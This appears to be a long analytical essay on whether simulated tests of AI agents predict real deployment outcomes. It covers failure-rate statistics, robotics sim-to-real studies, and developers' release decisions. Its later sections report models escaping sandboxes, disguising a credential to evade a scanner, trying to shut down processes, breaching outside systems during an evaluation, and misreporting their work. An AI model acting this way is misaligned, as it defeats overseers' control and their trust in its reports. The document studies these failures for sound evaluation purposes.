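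One reply was to build a reliable system from several less reliable programs. Suppose a company has a second agent check every payment, and each agent misses 1% of fake invoices. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 0.01%. But the second agent may well miss the same invoices as the first, especially if they run on the same model, and the rate could then be close to 1%. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

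Almost twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) answered other replies in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Some engineers rejected failure probabilities for software and wanted better engineering practices instead. Others argued that regulators were right not to require a demonstration that nobody could provide. Littlewood and Strigini replied that people can't settle which practices are safer without asking how often the resulting systems will fail. This seems right. If a company can't show that an agent is safe enough, that is a reason to limit the agent's authority rather than drop the requirement.

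A better reply is that faster computers make very long simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini accept this, but point out that the main doubts are then whether the simulation is accurate and whether the tester can recognise a failure. For instance, if a grader misses half of an agent's serious failures and finds none in 300 runs, the failure rate could be as high as 2%, rather than 1%.

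Butler and Finelli also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. A 1% yearly failure rate is about one failure per million hours, roughly a thousand times the hourly rate allowed for critical aircraft systems. They also made an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time, which describes most simulated businesses. Their argument is therefore much stronger against claims that an agent will practically never fail, and it doesn't show that testing an ordinary business agent is impossible.

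### Can testers manage with fewer runs?

Testers can simulate much less by skipping uneventful days and testing only dangerous situations. Suppose the invoice agent refuses 300 different fake invoices. The upper limit on its failure rate is then 1% per fake invoice, and if five arrive each year, the yearly risk is at most 4.9%. Reaching the same limit by simulating whole years would take about 60 clean runs, each with thousands of messages. But this works only if the 300 fakes resemble the ones real fraudsters will send and the firm knows how many to expect. It also doesn't cover other failures, such as paying an honest supplier twice.

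Angell and colleagues make failures more common in a different way. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the altered one. Suppose the altered model gives 50 harmful answers in 500 attempts, and each was 1,000 times less likely from the original. The estimated rate for the original is

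(50 ÷ 1,000) ÷ 500 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. The method matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

This requires access to the model's internal activity. The experiments covered single answers, and harmless rewording of a request could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. The method would probably be much less accurate for a simulated year, because small differences between the two models multiply with every token. A few runs could then determine most of the estimate.

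Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the most dangerous requests in a test to a much larger number of requests in use. They first estimate the probability *p* that each request will produce the bad behaviour, even if it usually doesn't. They then plot −ln(−ln *p*) for the ten highest probabilities against the logarithm of the number of requests, fit a straight line and extend it. Along this line, −ln *p* for the most dangerous request shrinks by about the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

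For example, suppose the most dangerous of 100 fake invoices works one time in 10,000, and the most dangerous of 1,000 works one time in 1,000. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in invoices, it will be 5.2 for 10,000 invoices and 3.9 for 100,000, and the most dangerous of those 100,000 would work about 2% of the time.

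Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were correct to within a factor of ten. That is impressive for behaviour that may never have appeared in the test, but too rough for many deployment decisions. If a forecast of a 4% yearly failure rate could be off by a factor of ten either way, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 40%, and the invoice firm's break-even point is well inside that range.

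Across a wider set of misuse tests, the method underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time. The larger sets of requests also came from the same source as the smaller ones, so the results don't show how well the method works when users or fraudsters change what they do. In tests of behaviour such as power-seeking, the models only answered multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what an agent would do with real tools.

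Counting near misses is another possible shortcut. Cases like the office vending agent's $5 MacBook deals, which never went through, are more common than completed disasters, but a tester still has to estimate how often they would become disasters. Suppose 300 runs produce six near misses and no serious failures. The near-miss rate is about 2%, but with only six cases, the chance that a near miss becomes a serious failure could be as high as 39%. Multiplying the two gives an upper limit of about 0.8% on the serious failure rate, hardly better than the 1% limit from 300 runs without a serious failure.

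Near misses are more useful if the tester can replay them. Continuing each of the six situations 50 times with an environment fork would give 300 short continuations. If none of them failed, the estimated limit would fall to about 0.02%. That figure is too optimistic, though, because the continuations come from only six situations and a seventh could be far more dangerous. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking a similar warning sign for models already in use, namely the highest probability of bad behaviour that any request has reached so far.

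Testers would save the most if the first few days of a run could predict the rest. Akkil and colleagues call it an open question whether they can. Their simulated towns in Emergence World began to differ clearly within the first week of a 15-day run. The researchers ran each kind of town several times and report the same broad outcome each time, but they publish detailed figures for only one run of each.

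Those figures show how an early trend can mislead. Crime rose steadily throughout the run in the Gemini town, but in the mixed town it rose quickly and then levelled off, so extending the early trend would have predicted too much crime. An observer who watched only crime would have thought the GPT-5-mini town was doing well, because it had very little, but all ten of its agents died before the end. To find out whether early signs predict later failures, researchers would have to choose the signs and record their forecasts in the first week, then check them against many complete runs.

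## What study would show that a test predicts deployment results?

To show that a test predicts deployment results, researchers would have to score a range of agents on it, deploy the same agents, and compare the two sets of results. The shops and cafés that agents have run so far can't provide this comparison, because they differed from one another in almost every way. Most existing measurements compare one test with another.

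### How well does one test predict another?

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyses a competition for agents that help maintain industrial equipment, such as chillers. Although 149 teams registered, only about two dozen scored above zero. On the planning track, teams improved the prompts that turn a request into a plan, and on the execution track, the software that carries out the plan. Every team used the same language model. Teams could see their scores on 11 public tasks, and the organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden tasks involving other kinds of equipment.

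The rank correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69 for the 20 planning entries (95% interval about 0.35 to 0.87) and −0.13 for the 13 execution entries (about −0.64 to 0.45). Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores carry no information about hidden ones, but 13 entries are too few to show that, since the true correlation could be moderately positive.

With only eleven tasks, chance can also change the scores a lot. The leader in execution fell from 72.73% on the public tasks to 45.45% on the hidden ones, or from eight tasks solved to five. Because the organisers picked each team's best public entry, some of those entries probably scored well partly by luck. All the teams used the same model, so they may have been closer in ability than the agents a company would choose between, which would make any ranking less stable.

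On the hidden tasks, the ranking partly held for planning but not at all for execution, even though the average score fell by 11.3 points in planning and only 1.4 points in execution. Someone who checked only the averages would have trusted the execution scores more.

Rankings also change between benchmarks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, by Patel and colleagues, reports that Bandel and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 across six agent benchmarks. At 0.85, an agent that does well on one benchmark will usually do well on the other, but at 0.32 it often won't. Even a single change to a simulated business can greatly affect profits. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), the same 12 models made an average profit of $3,076 when they ran a vending machine alone and $1,447 when they had competitors.

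### Why are hidden tasks not deployments?

Hidden tasks show whether a team has fitted its agent too closely to the public ones. But the competition's hidden tasks used the same software and the same kind of automatic judge as the public tasks. No maintenance worker acted on the agent's advice, and a wrong diagnosis couldn't damage a chiller. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes ranking agents by how well their scores carry over to new tasks, reworded tasks and other kinds of equipment. Patel and colleagues accept that this wouldn't link the scores to real outcomes, such as how often operators override the agent or how many false alarms it raises.

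Hidden tasks can also share the public tasks' flaws. Ndzomga cites a review which found that, in seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks, an agent could pass without the skill being tested or the grader accepted wrong answers. A grader that accepts wrong answers on public tasks will probably accept them on hidden ones too, and the two sets of scores will then agree because they share the same errors.

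Real users also change what they ask for, depending on how well the agent does. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of two models that write e-mails. Both succeed on 90% of routine e-mails. On difficult ones, the old model succeeds 30% of the time and the new model 70%. The new model's routine e-mails are often excellent, so most of its users come back with something difficult, while most of the old model's users bring more routine work. On these second requests, the old model succeeds 83.3% of the time and the new one 72.2%.

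A test with fixed tasks would favour the new model, while a live experiment that counted successes would favour the old one. More data wouldn't resolve this, because the two methods measure different things. Replaying old conversations has the same limitation as a fixed test. Li shows that the two rankings will agree if the new model's lead on fixed tasks is large enough compared with the change in what users ask for. The choice of outcome therefore matters in a study of shops, because a good agent might attract more special orders and fail at more of them, yet still earn more.

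### How have robotics researchers done it?

Robotics researchers can directly compare a robot's results on the same task in a real room and in a simulation of that room. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, did this with nine models that steer a wheeled robot around obstacles. They scanned a laboratory in three layouts and had each model drive five routes three times in each layout, both in the room and in the simulation, for a total of 810 runs. The runs in the real room took 40.5 hours.

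The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. In the simulation, a robot that hit a wall slid along it, and the models had learned to take shortcuts this way. The real robot stopped when it touched a wall. Nearly all the models therefore succeeded almost every time in the simulation, while their real success rates varied widely.

Kadian and colleagues then tried combinations of two settings, sliding and random errors in the robot's movement. The correlation rose most, to 0.844, when they turned both off. Real robots do make random errors, so this combination wasn't the most realistic in every respect. The researchers also chose it using the same nine models and real runs on which they measured the improvement. They would have needed to test it on new models to find out whether the corrected simulation predicts real performance.

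A much larger study by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), compared simulated results with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a model that controls a two-armed robot. The simulator is a video model that takes a picture of the scene and the robot's planned movements and generates a video of what would happen. People judged whether the robot had succeeded. The researchers ran five kinds of task, such as putting a snack bar into a lunch bag, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction.

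The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. The researchers also tested the best version under four kinds of unfamiliar conditions. The simulator correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object to handle would hurt performance most and that a new background would hurt it less. Across these conditions, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86.

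In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), by contrast, the simulated scores were slightly too high, though they were also strongly correlated with real ones. Testers therefore have to measure each simulator's error rather than correct them all in the same direction. The error can also differ between the agents being compared. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) reports that simulated trials ranked two robot models in the same order as real trials in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the first model succeeded in 40% of real trials and 37.5% of simulated ones, while the second succeeded in 35% of real trials and 73.75% of simulated ones. The 5-point difference in real trials could be due to chance, but the second model's simulated success rate was almost 39 points higher than its real one.

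These studies are good precedents for the method, but they don't show that tests in simulated businesses predict results in real ones. An episode in the Gemini study lasted eight seconds, and a run in Kadian and colleagues' room took about six minutes. The researchers could put everything back and start again after each one, but nobody can reset a real shop once its customers have learned that the agent gives discounts.

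### The closest study of an AI assistant

Meta ran a similar check on changes to a chat assistant, described in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted to predict how a change would affect users' engagement over seven days. Each version of the assistant answered the same 4,832 prompts from past conversations. The researchers scored the answers with a classifier trained to predict whether a user would return within six hours. They then used earlier experiments to convert differences in score into expected differences in engagement.

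The researchers froze this method and then tested it on eight later experiments that randomly assigned users to different versions, giving 113 comparisons between a changed version and a control. The method's F1 score, which combines the share of its predicted changes that were real with the share of real changes it found, was 81.1%. It never predicted a significant change in the wrong direction. Using the classifier's score alone gave an F1 score of 34.3% and got the direction wrong 31 times.

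The classifier's result supports testing forecasts on later data. On an earlier set of comparisons, including some used in development, the classifier had reached 75.8% and the full method 82.9%, so without the later test the simpler score would have seemed nearly as good.

The study has important limits. Engagement isn't the same as usefulness, because users may return often to an assistant that wastes their time. Li and colleagues made every prediction before the relevant experiment began, as OpenAI did for some of its forecasts, but they didn't fix their analysis plan in advance. Many of the 113 comparisons shared a version of the assistant, so they aren't all independent tests. The predictions also agreed less with the experimental results when the two versions used models from the same capability tier, which is when a company most needs help choosing.

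### A study of agents that run shops

Vending machines would be a sensible place to start, because they are cheap and one operator can run many of them. Researchers could test 30 agents in simulation, then give each agent four real machines, one in an office, one in a gym, one in a college and one in a railway station. Within each kind of site, they would assign machines to agents at random, because otherwise they might give the best locations to the agents they expect to do well.

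The study should include several kinds of site because success in one may not carry over to another. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* describes an industrial test in which the pass rate was 84.1% for tasks about bearings but 42.7% for similar tasks about motors.

The researchers should choose the main outcome before the first sale. Profit over six months is the obvious choice, but they also have to decide whether to subtract the cost of running the model. In *AutoVend*, where each agent manages 20 simulated machines, dividing each model's return by its running cost changed the rankings. Four of the five agents also did worse than a simple program that restocks by fixed rules. An agent that can't beat such a program isn't worth its fees, so a study of a real deployment should include one for comparison.

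All the agents should use the same scaffold, both in the simulation and at their machines, so that differences in profit can't come from better tools.

Staff will have to block some of the agents' decisions, which could hide large differences between agents. The researchers should therefore write the rules for intervening before the study starts, and the staff who apply them shouldn't know which model they are supervising. The researchers should also log every intervention and estimate what the blocked decision would have cost. If an agent made $3,000 but staff stopped it from spending $2,000 on a fraudulent order, the study should report both the $3,000 and the $1,000 it would have made without the intervention.

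Complete logs of the agents' actions would also help explain a poor forecast. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that one specific failure can severely limit an agent's usefulness even as its benchmark scores rise. For example, an agent might choose good stock but fail whenever a supplier's website requires it to log in again.

Before the machines open, the researchers should give an outside party each agent's expected profit, a range that should include the actual profit 80% of the time, and the probability of a loss. They should also hand over the program that will score these forecasts, so that nobody can later choose a measure that makes them look better.

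The study should score the forecasts in several ways because a good ranking can still lead to a bad decision. Suppose agents A, B and C make real profits of $5,000, $4,800 and $1,000, and two tests each put one pair in the wrong order.

| Order predicted by the test | Rank correlation | Mean maximum rank violation | Loss from choosing the top agent | Loss from choosing the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
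| B, A, C | 0.5 | $133 | $200 | $0 |
| A, C, B | 0.5 | $2,533 | $0 | $3,800 |

Rank correlation treats the two mistakes as equal. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) discusses a measure for choosing robot models, the mean maximum rank violation, that takes their size into account. For each agent, it finds the largest real difference in performance between that agent and any other that the test ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences. But the second test's large mistake doesn't affect a company that wants only one agent, so the researchers should also calculate the loss for the decisions that companies would actually make.

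The researchers should check calibration separately. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about 24 of the 30 profits should fall inside the 80% ranges. They can also compare the forecast number of losses with the actual number. Thirty agents are enough to reveal badly overconfident forecasts of ordinary losses, but too few to check forecasts of very rare failures.

### How many agents and machines?

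A correlation from a few agents is very uncertain. To calculate a 95% interval for a correlation *r* among *n* agents, statisticians first convert it to

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)]

then add and subtract 1.96/√(*n* − 3), and convert both ends back. For an observed correlation of 0.7, *z* is 0.867. With ten agents, the ends are 0.126 and 1.608, which convert back to correlations of 0.13 and 0.92.

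| Number of agents | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 to 0.92 |
| 30 | 0.45 to 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.58 to 0.79 |

A study of ten agents can't distinguish a nearly useless test from an excellent one. A study of thirty can show that a test is somewhat useful, but not whether it is moderately or very good. The agents also need to be reasonably independent. Thirty versions of three models would provide less evidence than 30 different models, because versions of the same model probably share the same weaknesses. Small samples also limit the robotics results. With nine models, Kadian and colleagues' correlation of 0.18 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.55 to 0.75.

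Luck at the real machines makes the problem worse. Suppose the agents' true average profits have a standard deviation of $1,000, while differences between locations and ordinary luck add a standard deviation of $2,000 at each machine. Even a perfect test could then have an expected correlation of only

√[1,000² / (1,000² + 2,000² / *m*)]

with the measured profits, where *m* is the number of machines per agent. That is 0.45 with one machine each, 0.71 with four and 0.89 with 16. In these conditions, 120 machines would make a perfect test look merely good, and the researchers would need 480 to get close to its true accuracy. They could reduce the noise more cheaply by adjusting for each location's earlier sales.

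Running more simulated trials also helps. *RoboWorld* (2026) compared eight robot models' simulated scores with a leaderboard of real results, and the correlation improved as the number of simulated trials increased. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, using 752 real trials, but its estimates were less certain for opening and closing things, for which it had fewer real trials.

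### What must the test beat?

A study would need to show that a test such as a simulated year of running vending machines predicts profit better than a general capability score, which a company can look up for free. A positive correlation between test results and profit isn't enough, because more capable models tend to do better at many things. If the general score predicts profit just as well, the simulation adds nothing to the forecast.

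Suppose that the simulation's correlation with profit is 0.7, the general score's is 0.6, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. Among agents with similar general scores, the correlation between the simulation and profit is then

(0.7 − 0.6 × 0.8) / √[(1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.8²)] ≈ 0.46

The simulation therefore adds useful information in this example. But with 30 agents, the 95% interval for this figure is about 0.11 to 0.71, and with ten it is about −0.30 to 0.86. A study with ten agents could find a high correlation with profit without showing that the simulation was worth running.

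Another rival forecast is that each new model will make the same profit as its predecessor made last year at the same kind of site. When OpenAI forecast misbehaviour, assuming no change was hard to beat. If last year's profits are off by an average of $900 per machine and the simulation's forecasts by $850, the simulation has reduced the average error by only $50. The researchers should give both rival forecasts to the outside party along with their own, so that they can't choose a weak rival after seeing the results.

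### Would the test predict the effect of a change?

Even a test that beats both rivals may mislead a developer who uses it to improve an agent. Medical researchers face this problem with surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for outcomes that matter to patients. Blood pressure, for instance, can stand in for strokes, which may take years to occur.

A surrogate measure can predict who will do badly without showing whether a treatment works. Heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors once gave many of them drugs to suppress those beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s, the drugs suppressed the beats, but two of them led to more deaths than a placebo did.

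The same could happen with an agent. Suppose that, across many models, every extra $1,000 in a simulation goes with an extra $200 at a real machine. A developer then trains one model to bargain harder, and its simulated balance rises by $3,000. The pattern across models predicts an extra $600 in real profit. But if the new tactics work only on simulated suppliers, real profit won't rise, and it could fall if real suppliers stop answering. So it matters whether the business training that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 and removed from its successor taught a skill that works outside simulations.

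A validation study should also test pairs of agents that differ by one deliberate change, such as a new prompt, a better memory tool or extra training. The researchers would randomly assign both versions to real machines, then compare the change in simulated score with the change in profit. They would need several pairs, because the test has to predict which of many changes will help. Meta's study compared changed versions with controls in this way, but it measured engagement rather than profit.

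Measuring small improvements with vending machines is expensive because it takes many machines. If the standard deviation is $2,000 per machine, estimating a $500 improvement with a standard error of $250 takes 128 machines for each version. An online shop or a customer-service team could measure small improvements more easily because it can randomly assign thousands of customers to the two versions.

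### Costs and customers

A study like this is expensive because it needs many sites, but its cost depends even more on the kind of business. Rent alone for 120 stores over six months would be $5.4 million at the San Francisco store's rate of $7,500 a month. Vending machines would cost far less, but the result would apply mainly to vending machines.

Simulated runs can replace some real trials, but only after researchers know that simulated results correlate well with real ones. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SureSim, a method that combines many simulated robot trials with a few paired real ones. When the correlation was low, the combined estimate was no more precise than one from the real trials alone.

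Real customers also bear some of the risk. Researchers can limit it by telling customers that an agent runs the machine, guaranteeing refunds, capping the agent's spending and requiring approval for messages to strangers. If researchers stop a dangerous agent, they should count that as a failure and keep the agent in the results. Otherwise the study couldn't show whether the test predicts the worst outcomes.

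The Gemini Robotics Team's approach is better suited to failures that are too harmful to allow even in a supervised trial. The team's simulator predicted that a robot would close a laptop with scissors inside, and the team then confirmed the behaviour with props. Researchers could similarly give an agent a real supplier's website and a payment system that moves no money. This would show whether a predicted failure can happen with real software, but not how often it would happen in a real business.

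### New models, missing failures and training for the test

Developers may replace a model before a six-month study of it ends. The study can still be useful if its purpose is to validate the test rather than choose a model. Researchers could start four new agents every quarter and freeze their forecasts each time, for a total of 32 agents in two years. They should keep at least one old model running throughout, so that they can distinguish improvements in the agents from a general rise in snack sales. If the simulation changes substantially, they have to start counting agents again.

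Companies will also deploy only the agents that score well, which makes a good test look worse than it is. Suppose the correlation between test scores and profit is 0.7 among all agents, and both follow a normal distribution. Among the top half by test score, the correlation is only about 0.51, and among the top fifth it is about 0.42. Researchers who study only deployed agents could therefore reject a useful test. They would also learn nothing about agents that scored poorly but would have done well in deployment. To avoid this, researchers should deploy agents from the whole range of scores and give the weaker ones smaller budgets. Each agent must then have the same budget limit in the simulation as in deployment, or researchers won't be able to tell whether poor results come from a weak agent or a small budget.

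A test that predicts well today may stop doing so once developers train agents to do well on it. The robots that slid along walls illustrate this risk. Keeping some simulated suppliers and customers secret would help, but agents can still learn habits that work on all the simulated ones. Researchers should therefore check whether the test still predicts real results for each new group of agents. If simulated balances keep rising while real profits stay the same, the earlier correlation no longer justifies using the test.

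## Which deployment decisions do developers and companies base on such tests today?

Developers and companies rarely base a deployment decision on test results alone. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic used tests to judge whether a model was fit to release and which safeguards it needed, but OpenAI's pauses followed incidents rather than test results. Companies that use agents have mostly relied on people to check the agents' work. Neither the developers nor the companies gave an agent's profit in a simulated business as a reason for any of these decisions.

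### OpenAI's pause and restart

In 2026, OpenAI allowed limited internal use of a new model built to work alone for very long periods. Its usual tests hadn't revealed the problems that followed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions ask for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the software meant to cut it off from outside systems, and then posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point, so their good behaviour was weak evidence of how a more persistent model would behave.

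In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using a login credential to look for other systems' private solutions. The model then split the credential in two, disguised the pieces and put them back together when it needed the credential. A monitor that checks one action at a time could approve each of these steps.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, so it restored limited access.

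OpenAI doesn't say how many situations it replayed or how much misbehaviour it would have accepted. Its severity ratings also seem to depend partly on luck. In one "low-severity" case, the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop on a machine, and failed only because the command timed out.

OpenAI could check this forecast because the model went back into use. Over several weeks, OpenAI saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards. But outsiders can't calculate an upper limit on the failure rate without the number of sessions, and the record may leave out any circumvention the monitor missed.

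Good behaviour in one setting also doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another. That July, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

### GPT-6 Astra and the model OpenAI withheld

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. It also built a test based on the incident, which checks whether a model given a very hard or impossible task will go beyond the target it is allowed to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, starting with a limited set of organisations.

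Another test gave the opposite ranking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. These attacks reach a target by tampering with software it relies on. OpenAI's 0% result is good evidence that it had fixed something close to the failure it already knew about, but much weaker evidence that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authority in general.

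OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but shelved it in late September after internal tests. The model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which she said is particularly high for models released to users. The published accounts don't include how often the model overstepped or what rate OpenAI would have accepted.

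This makes it hard to interpret OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to the model's system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it described its work inaccurately. Both decisions could be right, since leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than making a false claim. But outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed or whether OpenAI lowered the standard.

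OpenAI also considered other evidence and safeguards. Before giving more of its staff access to GPT-6.2 Astra, it studied the model's behaviour, isolated its own research systems better and built a central system that monitors models' tasks and can stop them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

OpenAI's thresholds for dangerous abilities are more explicit. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that a model reaches the Critical level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI can still release a model at this level with stronger safeguards, and it has released several. In a test using recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6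 Astra. OpenAI tightened its default restrictions on cybersecurity requests, although this also blocks some legitimate research.

Developers can base a decision more easily on a test of ability than on a test of conduct. One successful attack proves that a model can carry out that attack, but to decide whether a model is honest enough to release, a developer has to estimate how often it will mislead people in use.

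### What a withheld model leaves unknown

OpenAI's tests implied that GPT-6.1 Astra would exceed its authority with users more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Nobody can check this prediction, because GPT-6.1 Astra never reached users.

A developer that releases only the models that pass a test can find out which bad models the test missed, but not which good models it rejected. Suppose the developer tests 20 models, releases the 12 that pass and withholds the other eight. Ten of the released models behave well and two behave badly. The test was right about 18 of the 20 models if all eight withheld models would have behaved badly, but about only ten if all eight would have behaved well. The developer can't tell which, because it sees only how the released models behave.

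Withholding a model can still be the right decision, since a needless delay may do far less harm than a serious failure. A developer can also partly check its forecast by using the withheld model internally under close monitoring, although staff will probably give it different work than customers would. Releasing an improved successor doesn't test the original forecast, because the developer has changed the model. A developer also can't responsibly release a random sample of its rejected models, as a company might with harmless ideas for a website.

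Safeguards can make a correct forecast look wrong. If a test correctly predicts 50 harmful actions in 10,000 sessions, and the developer adds a monitor that blocks 45 of them, only five will cause harm. The developer can tell that the test was right only by counting the blocked attempts too.

### How Anthropic weighs its tests

Anthropic's latest system card, from November 2026, covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox on more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

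On its own, this result predicts a much safer model. But Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected a test, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Suspicion probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because Claude Opus 5.5 voiced it less often and scored nearly as well, at 3.3%. Anthropic also considered monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, tests by outside organisations, and studies of the model's internal activity, and judged the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations to be low.

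In September, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, but still released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Nobody can check such a rating the way OpenAI checked its forecast rates, because a year without a catastrophe would fit either rating. The change shows that Anthropic gave weight to evidence from outside its planned tests.

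On automated AI research, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 considers whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI development. It concludes from internal measures that this hasn't happened, and adds that the model is still far from being able to replace Anthropic's researchers. Tests by outsiders were consistent with these conclusions.

METR's October estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic was just short of a doubling. The margin seems small, although METR may have measured progress somewhat differently from Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, strongly objects to Anthropic's later conclusions about autonomy. Anthropic is judging its own product, and when an estimate is this close to a threshold, the decision depends heavily on who weighs the remaining evidence.

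### What the European Union asks of evaluations

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, calls for rigorous evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result reflects the model rather than a flaw in the test, and reproducibility means that repeating the evaluation gives the same result.

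The code also asks developers to test models with tools and scaffolds like those they will have in use, and to keep monitoring them after release. It doesn't set a minimum for how closely test results must match later behaviour, so developers have to argue that their tests have external validity, and regulators have to judge that argument without an agreed threshold.

### How much independence do companies allow?

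*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the main survey of agents in use, found that companies limited how much agents did without human intervention. It surveyed 306 people who build agents, but bases its main results on the 86 whose systems were in use or in a pilot, along with 20 detailed case studies. In 68% of these systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. In 74%, the builders relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent, and 75% of teams used expert feedback or live comparisons between versions instead of a formal benchmark.

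A run of Vending-Bench 2 takes thousands of messages, so it tests agents working with more independence than most of these companies allowed. A company that checks an agent every ten steps has little need to predict how it will behave after thousands. Many teams also tried agents on their own employees first, where mistakes did less harm and people could watch more closely.

The survey dates from 2025 and drew heavily on the researchers' own contacts, so today's limits may be looser. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users gave its coding agent, Claude Code, more independence as they gained experience. New users let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests they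 were still watching but had stopped approving every step.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth, without jumps when Anthropic released better models, so trust may have mattered more than new test results.

In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents running on Anthropic's models in companies' own software, 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible. A model classified the actions by looking at each one on its own, and some of them may have been tests.

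### A default that Anthropic changed on test evidence

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for many customers. In this mode, an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the company spent months testing whether this was at least as safe as an average user who approves actions by hand. That question is easier to answer than how often the agent will cause serious harm, because it requires only a comparison.

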